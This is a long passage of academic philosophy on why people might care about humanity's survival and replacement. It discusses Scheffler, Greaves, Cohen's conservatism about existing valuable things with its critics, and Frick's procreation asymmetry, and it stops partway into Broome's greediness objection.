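Scheffler bases reasons of interest on the afterlife conjecture. If much of what we do would be worth less without people after us, each of us has an interest in there being such people. Besides long-term research and traditions, Scheffler includes the many activities that people take up partly to belong to something larger than themselves. A philosopher, for example, doesn't want to be "a solipsistic scribbler labouring at a private diary". History and literature also help us to imagine what human societies might become, which is less interesting if those societies have no future.

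*On value dependence and meliorative projects* (2021) compares humanity's end with the death of an individual. People who are about to die can still find much value in the life they have left, so perhaps humanity could too. One difference is that a dying person can leave unfinished work to others. A doctor with six months to live can train her replacement, unlike the last doctor on earth. The comparison works better for the conversations and meals that dying people enjoy without expecting anything to come of them.

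In her critical review of the book, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves questions whether having future people to serve makes our lives better. Given that there will be future people, a life spent partly in their service may well be better than one that ignores them. But it doesn't follow that such a life is better than the one we could have had if no future people were coming and we had adapted to that. She also wonders whether it is healthy to want so much to be needed, when one could learn to appreciate the present.

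Even if these doubts have answers, reasons of interest reach no further than the conjecture they rest on, which means the next few generations.

### Valuation

People are attached to many things besides humanity that would end with it. Scheffler mentions beautiful singing, intimate friendship, warm family celebrations and hilarious jokes. If humanity ended, nobody would be left to sing, or to care about singing or anything else. *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* (Meijers and Wolters, 2020) quotes his summary that "the future of humanity is the future of value". Unlike reasons of interest, these reasons don't depend on how one's own life would be affected. Someone who can't sing, and whose days would go on much as before, can still be sorry that there will be no more singing.

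Nobody wants a pleasant dinner with friends to go on forever, but Westerink points out that one can still want there always to be such dinners. This attachment to a kind of thing helps extend reasons of valuation to the far future. For example, most of today's jokes will be forgotten within a century, but people may still be making each other laugh in a hundred thousand years.

But attachments to kinds of things provide weaker reasons against replacing humans. Crocker imagines that aliens crash-land among the ageing last generation in *The Children of Men* and eagerly take up human culture, from debating whether Hamlet was truly mad to collecting beer bottle caps. The old people might still regret the end of the species, but much less than if human culture were ending too. Crocker concludes that interest, valuation and reciprocity have more to do with culture than with human generations.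 That seems right about valuation, at least if the aliens enjoy *Hamlet* and don't just preserve it.

### Reciprocity

Scheffler argues that we depend on future people, even though they seem unable to do anything for us, since causes don't run backwards in time. Many of our activities get part of their value from the prospect that future people will exist, and we would be profoundly distressed if they weren't going to. They in turn depend on us for nearly everything. He thinks that people who are moved by reciprocity elsewhere, as when a son looks after the mother who once looked after him, will be moved by it here too if they notice the dependence, though he isn't confident that they will notice it.

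Corvino makes the idea more tangible in *Why we need future generations*. He argues that the prospect of future generations lets people now living maintain a forward-looking economy that preserves its capital. For example, few people would lend money for forty years if nobody would be around to repay it.

Reciprocity still looks like the weakest of the four. Meijers and Wolters find it hard to see how the dependence produces a non-moral reason, because people who return favours may do so partly out of a sense that they ought to. Extinction raises a further difficulty. A son who neglects his mother fails to repay someone who has helped him, but if humanity ends, the people we should have repaid never exist and have done nothing for us. Reciprocity could well be a reason to leave a decent world to the people who will come after us, but it is much less clearly a reason to make sure that anyone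 does.

Like interest, reciprocity applies mainly to the next few generations. By the hundredth it is hard to see what we would be repaying.

### What people love when they love humanity

Meijers and Wolters suggest that love may be the most fundamental of the four reasons. People invest in projects that outlast them because they already care what happens afterwards, and this investment makes them dependent on future people. If so, these reasons depend largely on what people love.

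R. Jay Wallace, an American moral philosopher, argues that the humanity we love is a species that has historically sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings, not merely a biological kind. In one of Crocker's cases, aliens kidnap the residents of Calgary and raise their descendants in total ignorance of all human culture. If everyone else then died, the biological species would survive, but on Wallace's account most of what we love would be gone. Crocker, however, thinks we might still love these people enough to want to send them care packages.

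Wallace's account also gives some support to worries about genetic enhancement. He notes that nearly all meaningful human activities depend in some way on our biological limits, so people who changed those limits too much might find that the activities had lost their value. For example, a marathon wouldn't be much of an achievement for someone who never got tired.

Love of humanity, in this sense, gives us reasons to care about future generations, but Wallace says these aren't reasons for direct concern about individual future people. Nobody can be attached to a particular person who will be born in 2300, since nobody knows who that will be. Similarly, a lifelong supporter of a football club wants it to have players in fifty years, and wants them to play well, but doesn't love those players and would be just as happy with different ones. Someone who loves humanity likewise wants there to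 be future people, without wanting any particular one of them to exist for that person's own sake.

The two kinds of concern can conflict. Wallace considers Nietzsche's worry that social conditions that met most people's basic needs might be bad for genuine cultural accomplishment. Someone who loved humanity in Wallace's sense might regret such a society, while someone who cared about the people in it would probably be delighted. Love of humanity therefore can't replace concern for future people's welfare, and anyone sensible would want both.

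### The reason that doesn't need an attachment

Scheffler thinks that people who rightly love humanity must be right that it is valuable, and that its value gives even people who don't love it some reason to want it to continue. Similarly, if a rug has been in your family for generations, you have special reasons to look after it, but other people still have some reason not to destroy it. Meijers and Wolters report that Scheffler considers this attachment-independent reason weaker than the other four. But because it doesn't depend on anybody's feelings, it can't fade as those feelings do, and he suggests that it may be a reason to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, provided people can flourish.

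Scheffler's reasons for valuing humanity's continuation aren't reasons to have as many people as possible, because he denies that something's value is by itself a reason to make more of it. Suppose humanity could last equally long with 5 billion or 10 billion people in each generation, and everyone would flourish either way. Total utilitarianism counts the larger population as twice as good, but Scheffler's reasons don't favor either. Meijers and Wolters reply that he still has a minimal axiology, because he is committed to ranking a world where humans go on flourishing above one where they don't. This seems right, but the ranking implies so little about numbers that he still avoids most of the usual puzzles about population size.

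Wallace adds that this independent value could be relational or non-relational. Presumably this means that humanity could be valuable only for those who stand in some relation to it, such as being human, or valuable regardless of any such relation. Only non-relational value would give a reason to a complete outsider. Frick's claim that humanity has final value is close to this part of Scheffler's view, but it is Frick's main argument.

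### Greaves's objections

Greaves agrees that we have powerful reasons to care about future generations, but thinks Scheffler exaggerates how much his reasons differ from broadly utilitarian ones. On what she calls a fairly conservative estimate, there will be 10¹⁶ future people if humanity doesn't end prematurely. Raising the chance of imminent extinction by one in ten million would then mean the loss of a billion lives on average, which she treats as roughly as bad as wiping out a tenth of the population over the next century. With so much at stake, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to pay much attention to how expecting others to come after them makes people feel better about their own lives as they cycle to work or hang out the laundry.

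Scheffler says this misreads reasons of interest. We have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us, so they don't matter to us solely because of that interest. Greaves answers that reasons of interest then add nothing to the other reasons. If future people matter to us because we love humanity, the real reason is love, and if they simply matter, the real reason is the utilitarian one.

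She seems to be right about each person's own interest. A father who loves his daughter has a reason to want her to be happy, and his life will also go better if she is, but it would be odd for him to count this as a second reason to help her. Other people's interests are different. Meijers and Wolters observe that if justice requires us to protect people's ability to live as they think best, and if people need there to be future generations for that, then we may owe it to our contemporaries to keep humanity going. That reason is neither selfish nor a matter of adding up future welfare. (It would presumably lapse if everyone willingly took Glover's drug.)

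Greaves also complains that reasons of love and valuation largely describe what we care about. Readers who wanted to know why they should worry about future generations may end up asking the similar question of why they should love humanity. Scheffler intends more than a description, because he thinks an attachment to something valuable gives a person reasons, as a friendship does. But someone attached to something worthless, such as a family feud, has no good reason to keep it going. Scheffler therefore needs to explain why humanity is worth loving, and Meijers and Wolters are not certain that he can do so without appealing to moral commitments.

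Greaves's most important suggestion is that Scheffler's reasons come from the same source as the welfare answer. Future generations matter, and they come to matter to us because we recognise this and are "somewhat decent creatures". We love humanity, value what would make future lives good, and take satisfaction in protecting them. On this reading, Scheffler has found more motives for doing what utilitarians already recommend. Greaves adds that utilitarians needn't say much about duty, and that most of them, including Mill, have allowed for motives other than sympathy.

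This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians neglect motivation. It is less convincing as an account of the reasons themselves, because reasons of love and welfare aggregation sometimes favour different outcomes. The welfare aggregation view favours peacefully replacing humanity with happier successors. Someone who loves humanity would still have a reason to be sorry, just as a widow can grieve for her husband even if there are happier men in the world. The outcomes favoured can differ even when only humans are involved. Suppose that humanity could have 100 billion more people over the next thousand years and then end, or 50 billion over the next ten thousand, all with equally good lives. Welfare aggregation favours the first outcome because total welfare is twice as high, but someone who loves humanity could prefer the second because humanity lasts ten times as long.

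Greaves could reply that love misleads us in these cases, as it does when it makes parents unfair to other people's children. She may be right, but she would then be arguing that welfare matters more than our attachments, or that our attachments give us no reasons here. Both claims are different from saying that the reasons come from welfare.

For most practical purposes, Scheffler's reasons and concern for future people's welfare support the same actions. Nuclear war would be terrible for future welfare and for everything Scheffler thinks we are attached to. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler (2021) says his reasons may "complement and cooperate with" moral motives, which may be too weak on their own to make people deal with such threats. Greaves is therefore largely right about ordinary extinction risks, where Scheffler's account mostly adds motives, but wrong about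 replacement, where it gives people a reason to object that the welfare answer doesn't.

### People without the attachments

A person with no friends lacks the reasons that friendship gives, but needn't have made a mistake in reasoning. Similarly, someone who doesn't love humanity, and whose pursuits don't depend on later people, lacks most of Scheffler's four reasons. Scheffler considers the ideal of freeing oneself from all attachments, and says only that it doesn't show that our bias towards existing attachments in particular is irrational. Someone who achieved that ideal would have none of the four reasons, and neither would an AI that had never formed attachments. By contrast, if Pummer is right that there is reason to create happy people, that reason applies to anyone who can press his button, whatever they love.

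In the lectures that became the book, Scheffler said that without such attachments it isn't clear how much reason we would have to care about humanity's survival. He can still tell the sage that humanity is valuable, but this relies on the attachment-independent reason, which he thinks is weaker. He would also have to persuade the sage of humanity's value without appealing to anything the sage already cares about.

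## Cohen's case for keeping existing valuable things

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that valuable things give people a reason to keep them just by existing. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. His best-known examples are works of art and institutions, but if humanity is valuable too, the bias should extend to it, so even someone who feels no attachment to humanity could have a reason to keep it.

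The essay began with a dispute at Cohen's own college. In the *Editor's Preface* to *Finding Oneself in the Other* (2012), the posthumous collection that includes the essay, Michael Otsuka explains that someone had proposed that All Souls College accept money from outside, and Cohen set out to defend leaving it as it was. He later swapped All Souls for a fictional college, for fear that critics would mock him for defending an elite institution he belonged to. Otsuka put All Souls back, partly because he realized that he would be preserving a valuable thing that might otherwise be lost. (Cohen remained firmly opposed to the Conservative Party.)

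### Particular, personal and given things

Cohen spends most of the essay on valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is, not merely for the value it contains. Someone who valued All Souls this way would object to closing it to pay for a slightly better college, because the new one wouldn't be All Souls.

People also value things because of their own relation to them. Cohen's example is a pencil eraser he had grown attached to. He didn't think it was especially valuable, and he wouldn't have expected anyone else to care about it. Quigley (2024) discusses this example in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*. Similarly, a fellow who has eaten lunch at All Souls for thirty years may want it to stay open whether or not it is a good college.

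Cohen's last idea is that people should accept some things as given. Quigley quotes his remark that an "attitude of universal mastery over everything" is repugnant and, taken to the limit, insane. Cohen imagines a man who slowly replaces the parts of his body with artificial ones. Presumably each new part works at least as well as the old one, and the case is disturbing because the man treats nothing about himself as given.

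All three ideas could apply to humanity. Personal value is close to Scheffler's reasons of love, and accepting the given is relevant to the gradual change case. But only the value of particular things might give a reason to people who have no special relation to humanity and no objection to mastery.

### Valuing and cherishing

Cohen supports the bias by contrasting valuing with cherishing. When you buy a car, you can sensibly say that you will value it "until something better comes along". You can't decide to cherish something until something better comes along. You might correctly predict that you will stop cherishing it, but if you already intend to trade it in at the first opportunity, you don't cherish it now. Similarly, a collector who would happily give up a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso doesn't cherish the Tintoretto. In paraphrase, the argument is:

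1. Things that are valuable for their own sake are worth cherishing.
2. To regard a thing as worth cherishing, you must think there is reason to regret its destruction as such.
3. People who care only about value never have reason to regret a thing's destruction as such, because they regret only the value lost, and a good enough replacement makes up for that.
4. So it is right to care about more than value, and to be biased in favour of the valuable things that exist.

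The third premise is hard to deny. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) illustrates it with money. You pick up a stranger's $10 bill from the footpath just as one of yours blows into the stranger's hand. Neither of you has anything to regret, because a banknote matters only for what it can buy. Cohen thinks that people who would replace any statue with a slightly better one treat statues like banknotes, as mere vessels of aesthetic value. He also denies that people are vessels of value, whereas Pummer's first argument for creating happy people treats them as at most containers for happiness.

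The first premise is more doubtful. There are far more fine paintings than anyone could cherish, so the premise can't mean that everyone ought to cherish all of them. It could mean that anyone who cherishes a fine painting is responding to it appropriately. That is plausible, but it supports the bias only for people who already cherish the painting, so the argument again depends on attachments.

People can also care about valuable things rather than value itself without favouring things that already exist, which leaves a gap before Cohen's conclusion. Quigley takes from Scheffler the example of Jill, a painter who cares about painting new pictures but not about how much good art there is in the world. She might even destroy one of her own pictures to make another that she knows will be worse, so she is neither maximizing value nor conserving anything. Nebel imagines that you lose a dress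 that once belonged to Princess Diana in the process of acquiring another of her dresses, which is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. He doesn't find it obvious that you have more to regret than if both dresses had been merely useful. Cohen himself wrote that in a reworked version of the essay he would put less emphasis on things that now exist.

### The claim in numbers

O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) states the claim more precisely, as the view that the existence of a finally valuable thing is itself a pro tanto reason to conserve it. Everyone agrees that a thing's value can be a reason to keep it, but Cohen claims that its existence gives a further reason, which a merely possible replacement doesn't share. Cohen wrote of "intrinsic" value, but Nebel recommends a wider notion, because Princess Diana's dress may be valuable for its own sake even though its value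 comes from who owned it and not from the cloth.

Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, turns the claim into a test. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that the existing thing gets. Then replacement is justified only if

y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose that a statue is worth 10 units and gets an extra 5 because it already exists. It should stay if the replacement would be worth 12, since that is less than the total of 15. If the replacement would be worth 100, perhaps the statue should go, unless there is some other objection to destroying it. Cohen called conservatism an "expensive taste", and in this case it can mean giving up as much as 5 units of value.

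Cohen declined to say how large the bias should be. Harry Brighouse's *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), a blog post about a draft of the essay, quotes Cohen's explanation that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about their proportions. Brighouse objects that how much one value matters relative to another is also a philosophical question. In a comment on the post, Thomas Hurka replies that philosophers often make general comparisons, such as equality against utility, but seldom attempt exact ones.

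Quigley suggests modelling the bias as a multiplier. A moderate conservative might count a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it really is, while multiplying by 3 would be indefensibly extreme. With a multiplier of 1.2, the statue worth 10 counts as 12, so it would tie with the replacement worth 12 and lose to anything better. The moderate bias therefore adds only 2 to the statue's value, compared with the bonus of 5.

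Bader points out that the form of the bias matters as well as its size. Suppose a fire threatens a painting worth 20 and ten figurines worth 1 each, and you can save either the painting or the figurines. If every valuable thing gets a fixed bonus of 5, the figurines count for 60 and the painting for 25, so you should save the figurines. This looks wrong. A multiplier gives the right answer, since it increases both totals by the same proportion.

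Bader's main objection is that the replacement will also exist once someone has made it. If existing things get a bonus of 5, the old statue's value rises from 10 to 15, but the new statue's will rise from 12 to 17, so the bias makes no difference. Cohen could reply that a thing gets the bonus only if it exists whatever we decide, which excludes the new statue while the decision is still open. But then the owner should be sorry about the exchange beforehand and glad about it afterwards.

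This change of attitude may not be as strange as it sounds. Someone who had good reason to wait before having children can be wholeheartedly glad, a few years later, that their particular child exists. Cases with two possible replacements are harder for Cohen. Suppose the bonus is still 5 and the owner could replace the statue worth 10 with one worth 14 or one worth 16. He should choose the one worth 16, since only that is enough of an improvement. If he wrongly chooses the one worth 14, switching to the other would then be an improvement of only 2, so he has no reason to correct his mistake and should keep what he has.

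Bader also asks whether a bad thing's existence is a reason to get rid of it, if a good thing's existence is a reason to keep it. If so, something worth −10 would count as −15, and replacing it with something worth −12 would seem to be an improvement. Once the new thing existed, it would count as −17, so replacing it with something worth −14 would seem better still. Someone who kept making such replacements would end up utterly miserable. Cohen's best defence is probably to deny the symmetry, since the argument from cherishing doesn't apply to things that nobody should cherish.

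Bader concludes that giving existing things extra value is the wrong way to show that they aren't replaceable. He thinks it is more promising to say that they have a status that people must respect. On that approach, the wrong done to a statue wouldn't be a loss of some amount of value that a replacement could make up for.

### Nebel's three versions

Nebel's own view follows a similar thought. He distinguishes three forms of conservatism, on each of which there can be reason to preserve a thing even if something just as good could take its place:

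- Existential conservatism, which is Cohen's view: there is reason to preserve any existing thing that has final value.
- Attitudinal conservatism, which is Scheffler's view: people have reason to preserve what they value, if it is worth valuing.
- Object-affecting conservatism, which is Nebel's view: there is reason to preserve a thing that is worth caring about for its own sake, when and because its preservation is good for it.

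Nebel thinks existential conservatism applies to too many things. A chalk drawing on a footpath may well have final value, but nobody has reason to preserve it forever. Cohen exempts bonfires and shooting stars because it is in their nature to end. One could add that a permanent chalk drawing would lose some of its charm, but Nebel replies that someone who let it wash away for that reason would be caring about the drawing's value rather than the drawing itself. Pleasant sensations raise the same problem. If you are enjoying a warm bath and could enjoy a slightly warmer one even more, you have no reason to preserve the present sensation.

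Existential conservatism also faces a problem when people could recover something they have lost. The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is missing. Suppose scholars find a fake version, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes and valuable in its own right, and could somehow exchange it for the original. Or suppose All Souls becomes a Christian rock record label and could change back the next day. In both cases, existential conservatism favours keeping what exists now. Quigley reports that Cohen accepted this implication but regarded it as a shortcoming.

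Attitudinal conservatism handles these cases better. People can value a chalk drawing partly because it won't last, they don't value a sensation in the way they value a friend, and they stay attached to the old All Souls for some time after it is gone. But Nebel thinks it covers too little, because it gives nobody a reason to save a masterpiece that no one has seen, or a wilderness on a distant planet. It also gives someone who dislikes opera no direct reason to save opera.

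To answer the objection that opera lovers would be hurt, Nebel imagines a case in which losing something you love would make room for something you would love even more, leaving you very slightly better off. He thinks a bystander should still save the first thing, and the reason can't be that you would otherwise be harmed. Quigley is not persuaded by the example of distant planets. Cohen was describing a disposition that nearly everyone has, Quigley argues, but most people don't worry about remote wildernesses. They even eat factory-farmed pigs without concern, though pigs have a much better claim to moral concern than a planet does.

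Object-affecting conservatism starts from the idea that some things, above all people, are worth caring about for their own sakes. If you care about your friend in this way, you want her life to go well, and dying young would be worse for her than living on. If she had never existed, nothing would have been worse for her. So caring about people for their own sakes gives us reason to keep them alive, but no reason to create more of them. This explains the bias toward existing things without giving them extra value for existing, and it avoids Bader's arithmetic, because a replacement loses nothing if nobody makes it.

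For people, this is the most convincing of the three explanations. Nebel would like to extend it to sculptures, ecosystems and friendships. He finds it plausible that grinding up a sculpture is bad for the sculpture, but he doesn't insist on this, and many readers will think that nothing is good or bad for a sculpture. Quigley adds that Nebel hasn't solved the problem of lost originals, because the originals in his examples are worth more than their replacements. Aristotle's text is worth more than the imitation, so even someone with no conservative leanings would want it back. If the two were equally worth caring about, Nebel's principle would give no reason to prefer the original.

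| Does it give a reason to preserve this? | Existential | Attitudinal | Object-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great painting that nobody knows about | Yes | No | Only if things can be good or bad for a painting |
| A chalk drawing, long after its artist meant it to fade | Yes | Not if people value it as fleeting | Probably not |
| A pleasant sensation | Yes | Not that particular sensation | No |
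| An equally good replacement for a lost original | Yes | Not until people grow attached to it | Yes, if it is worth caring about for its own sake |

### Other explanations

Cohen's examples might seem convincing for reasons that have little to do with conservatism. O'Brien argues that people's judgments about them fit standard, non-conservative views just as well. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows how a consequentialist could explain many such cases by counting historical significance as a final value. If an old statue's beauty is worth 10 and its history another 3, a new statue worth 12 isn't better, so the consequentialist would keep the old one without any bias toward existing things.

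A defender of Cohen can repeat the case with a new statue worth 15, which is better than the old one even when the old one's history is counted. Many people would probably still be reluctant to make the exchange, though they may be implicitly giving that history a value of more than 3. Sass allows that we may seem to have more reason to preserve historically significant things than the amount of value in them would justify. He suggests that a conservative can explain this by respect for a shared heritage, or by the virtue of having the right connection to it.

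O'Brien tries to remove such complications with a case called Mirrored Histories. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for equally long in both, but only the first history contains a loss. O'Brien thinks people who share Cohen's attitude will prefer the second history, and that many non-conservative views can't account for this.

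The preference might reflect only a wish to have good things still to come. O'Brien guards against this by stipulating that the person choosing will live alongside the thing for their whole life either way. Quigley accepts that the case may isolate a genuine conservative intuition but doubts that the intuition is strong. Cohen said that everyone sane has some conservative disposition, but someone indifferent between the two histories wouldn't seem insane. This criticism is fair, because people's reluctance to demolish their old school is much stronger than any preference between two infinite histories, so most of that reluctance must have another source.

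Quigley thinks the preference for keeping existing things comes from attachment. People grow familiar with the houses, cars and paintings in their lives, and losing them hurts. Someone deciding whether to replace a thing can weigh this harm against the benefits, like any other harm. The account applies to Cohen's worthless eraser as easily as to a masterpiece, and it explains why the wish to restore a lost thing fades as people get used to its replacement. It also applies to some things that have never existed. If someone has spent years designing her dream house, building it for her would be better than building a slightly superior house that she has never imagined.

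This would explain why people are conservative, but they might still be better off without the disposition. Quigley justifies the disposition by appeal to accepting the given. Someone who constantly compared his wife with potential replacements would probably be miserable, even if he sometimes found an improvement. Part of the benefit of conservatism comes from not making the comparison. On this account, conservatism doesn't conflict with maximizing value, because attachments and contentment are among the things to maximize.

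Quigley's account has a serious limitation when applied to humanity. The people who take Glover's drug are content, so none of them suffers from a severed attachment. And if humanity is violently replaced, nobody survives to grieve. Quigley allows that a readiness to overturn anything for the sake of improvement may be bad in itself. He could therefore criticize the people who took the drug for failing to accept what they had been given, but he couldn't say they had hurt anyone.

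*Warrants to conserve* (2021) offers what it calls a deflationary account, on which certain properties of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly warrant conserving it. If a cathedral has beautiful proportions, for example, those proportions (or the beauty they give it) might themselves be a reason to keep it standing, without any separate value that it has because it exists. This simplification is attractive, but anyone who applied it to humanity would have to say which of our properties warrant conserving us, and why the same properties in our possible successors wouldn't equally warrant creating them.

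The proposal is also meant to avoid status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are merely because they are that way. Cohen's view can look like this bias stated as a principle. Parents wouldn't want to exchange their children for others they would love even more. Perhaps this shows only that love distorts their preferences, in a way that is fortunate for everyone but not strictly rational. Cohen goes further, because he thinks even an impartial stranger has reason to regret the replacement of something valuable.

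A common sign of mere bias is that people would have preferred the alternative if they had started with it. Cohen's conservative shows this sign in a sense, since he openly says that he would have kept the statue worth 12 if it had existed first. This is consistent with his principle, but people's reluctance to replace things isn't strong evidence for that principle, because they would feel much the same reluctance if they were merely biased. The principle needs support from the argument about cherishing, which has the gaps described above.

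### Living people or humanity as a whole

Applying Cohen's view to extinction requires deciding which existing thing is valuable. If it is each living person, then conservatism adds to the case against violent replacement. In the invented figures used earlier, replacement caused a loss of 0.4 trillion units of welfare and a gain of a trillion. If existing people's welfare is multiplied by 1.2, the loss rises only to 0.48 trillion, which is still less than the gain. Only a multiplier above 2.5 would reverse the result. So a moderate bias toward existing people can't replace a constraint against killing.

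Conservatism about living people provides no objection in the cases of last generation and peaceful replacement. It applies only to people who already exist, and Nebel's principle gives no reason to create the people who never come into existence in those cases.

Bader explains that Cohen's "existing" things can include future things that are going to exist whatever we decide. But in these cases, whether there is a next generation depends on us. Everyone alive will die anyway, and either human children or artificial successors could come after them. Since neither group is bound to exist, the bias gives no reason to prefer the children.

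The view looks more promising if the valuable thing is humanity as a whole. All Souls College continues when individual fellows retire, but if it stopped electing new ones, it would end with the last of them, even if its buildings were still in perfect condition. Humanity likewise outlasts each of its members but needs new ones, so it would end if births stopped, without anyone attacking it.

Failing to renew humanity isn't the same as destroying it. The distinction matters a great deal for constraints, since most people think killing is much worse than letting die. It matters less for Cohen. According to Bader, he held that conservatism sometimes requires people to preserve a thing, not merely to refrain from destroying it. For example, an owner who lets rain from a leaking roof ruin a Tintoretto isn't excused by the fact that he never touched the painting. So if humanity is the right kind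 of thing, Cohen's view gives people some reason to have children, or at least to make sure that somebody does.

This reason is peculiar, though, because it favors creating people for the sake of something they will belong to. Mending a roof only protects the painting, whereas humanity survives by producing more people, each with a life of their own. The reason is also pro tanto, so other reasons could easily outweigh it if the new people could only have miserable lives, or if people had to be forced to become parents.

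Perhaps humanity is more like a bonfire, which nobody needs to keep burning forever. Nebel thinks we can have reason to stop a performance from being cut short but no reason to prolong it beyond its proper end. A song has a proper end because somebody wrote one, and a chalk drawing has one if its artist meant it to fade, but nobody wrote an ending for humanity. It would therefore be hard to show that stopping now would be humanity's proper end, and equally hard to show that humanity ought to last forever.

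Nebel's principle faces a further difficulty here, because it applies to humanity as a whole only if survival can be good for humanity and not just for particular people. He thinks a friendship can be better off if it continues, so he could say the same about the species. The outcome in Glover's case would then be bad for humanity. But it would still be good for every human being there will ever be, so people who doubt that an outcome can be bad when it is bad for no one are unlikely to be persuaded.

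Existential conservatism assumes only that humanity has final value, so it can apply even if humanity's end would harm no one. Cohen's principle doesn't establish that assumption, which Frick, who draws on Cohen, defends separately. Even if humanity has final value, the principle would protect it only while it still existed. If humanity changed gradually, the principle would count against each alteration beforehand, but once parents had altered their children, it would count in favour of keeping them that way.

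## Frick on well-being: reasons that depend on a person's existing

Nebel's idea was that caring about people gives us reason to keep them alive but no reason to create more of them. Johann Frick develops a similar idea about welfare in much more detail. If he is right, the happiness of future people is no reason to bring them into existence, and the Argument from Additional Lives fails.

Frick tries to explain the procreation asymmetry, which Pummer thinks nobody has managed to do. According to the asymmetry, a couple have a strong moral reason not to conceive a child who would live for two years in untreatable pain, but if the child would be happy, they may choose whether to have it. In his doctoral dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014), Frick credits Narveson with first discussing the asymmetry, in 1967. He later published the dissertation's main argument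 as *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick 2020).

The neutrality intuition, a parallel claim about outcomes, is that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome argued against it for almost fifteen years but admits he still finds it attractive. He points out that when people decide whether to make a road safer, they consider the people it would save but ignore those people's descendants, whose total well-being would be far greater.

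It is less clear how widely people share the asymmetry intuition. The economist Dean Spears ran two versions of a survey in which about 74% of participants said that a couple's next child being especially happy would be an ethical reason to have it. Only 12.5% in one version and 15.1% in the other gave answers that fit the asymmetry. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, thinks the questions were too crude to settle the matter. The couple in the survey are undecided, so learning that the child will be happy might just remove a worry about illness, and participants had no way of saying so. In Spears's other experiments, at most about 47% counted even the highest quality of life as a reason in favour. Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, grants that the asymmetry is attractive at first but argues that it loses its appeal on reflection.

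A good theory must deal with Parfit's non-identity problem as well as answer Pummer's question of why happiness should be different from misery. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a moderately happy child, X, or wait a little and have a different, very happy child, Y. She would lose nothing by waiting. Almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to wait, although X, whose life would be well worth living, could hardly complain if she didn't.

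Frick goes through several theories and finds that each gets at least one of these cases wrong:

| Whose welfare counts | Reason not to create a miserable child? | No reason to create a happy child? | Reason to have Y instead of X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, including merely possible people's (total utilitarianism) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only that of people alive now | No | Yes | No |
| Only that of people who ever actually live | Yes | Yes | No |
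| Everyone's misery, but only the happiness of people who will exist whatever we do | Yes | Yes | No |

The last three theories try to improve on total utilitarianism by changing whose welfare counts. Frick thinks the mistake is about how welfare counts.

### Why happiness matters

Total utilitarians think we should promote welfare, whether by helping existing people or by creating new ones. Frick points out that few people think about other values this way. We have reason to treat one another justly, for example, but it would be absurd to have children only so that more people would treat one another justly.

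He thinks total utilitarians get the order of explanation backwards. They think people matter because they contribute to total welfare, whereas he thinks people's welfare matters because people do. His argument that happiness is no reason to create someone goes roughly like this:

1. A person's happiness matters only because that person matters.
2. A person matters only because of certain properties that she has. (Frick would mention her ability to have reasons and choose ends, but nothing depends on which properties they are.)
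3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. So if nobody creates her, the fact that she isn't happy is not a matter of moral concern.
5. If there had been a moral reason to create her, ignoring it would have been a matter of moral concern.
6. So there was no such reason.

Adapting a remark of Jonathan Bennett's, Frick says that it is sad when a person lacks happiness, but not when happiness is absent because the person who would have felt it never exists.

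### One reason, two halves

This argument covers only happy children. Reasons that depend on a person's existing might also seem not to count against creating a miserable child, since that child doesn't exist yet either. Frick draws his solution from the practice of promising.

Suppose I could promise to walk your dog tomorrow. If I promise, I will have a reason to walk it. The fact that I would keep the promise is no reason to make it, but if I know I will be out of town, I have a reason not to make it. Frick finds the same pattern in prudence. Someone who climbs Everest needs a working oxygen mask, so not having one is a reason to stay at home, but having one is no reason to go.

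In each case, one could state the reason in two ways. Applied to having children, they are:

- Narrow scope: if I create a person, then I have a reason to make her life worth living.
- Wide scope: I have a reason to make it the case that (if I create a person, her life is worth living).

On the narrow version, I get the reason only by creating the person, so before conception I would have no reason against creating the child in untreatable pain. On the wide version, I already have the reason, and it concerns the whole conditional in the brackets. If I create a happy person, the conditional is true. If I create nobody, it is also true, because the "if" part is false. It is false only if I create someone whose life isn't worth living.

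To get from this to a reason for a particular act, Frick adapts two rules of inference from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan. Let R(p → q) mean that I have a reason to make it the case that if I do p, I do q. Then:

- Rule 1: from R(p → q), and the fact that I can no longer avoid doing p, infer that I have a reason to do q.
- Rule 2: from R(p → q), and the fact that I can't do q, infer that I have a reason not to do p.

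Let p be creating a child and q be giving that child a life worth living. If an incurable disease would make q impossible, Rule 2 gives me a reason not to create the child, which is the first half of the asymmetry. If I have already created a child, Rule 1 gives me a reason to make her life worth living. Neither rule gives me a reason to do p, so the fact that a child would be happy is never a reason to create her, which is the second half of the asymmetry.

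This doesn't yet explain why the woman should have Y instead of X, since both children would have lives worth living. Frick adds that one life can meet the standard of being worth living to a higher degree than another. Under his Selection Requirement, if I am going to create one of two possible people, both with lives worth living, I have a reason to create the one whose life would go better. He calls this a contrastive reason, meaning a reason to do one thing rather than another, which needn't be a reason to do either. For example, if you are going to lie to your mother, you have a reason to tell a small lie rather than a big one, but that isn't a reason to lie to her.

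### Broome's greediness objection

Broome has an influential objection to neutrality. Let A be an outcome in which three people have 3, 2 and 5 units of welfare, and let C be one in which the same three have 3, 2 and 4, and a fourth person exists with 4:

A = (3, 2, 5)

C = (3, 2, 4, 4)

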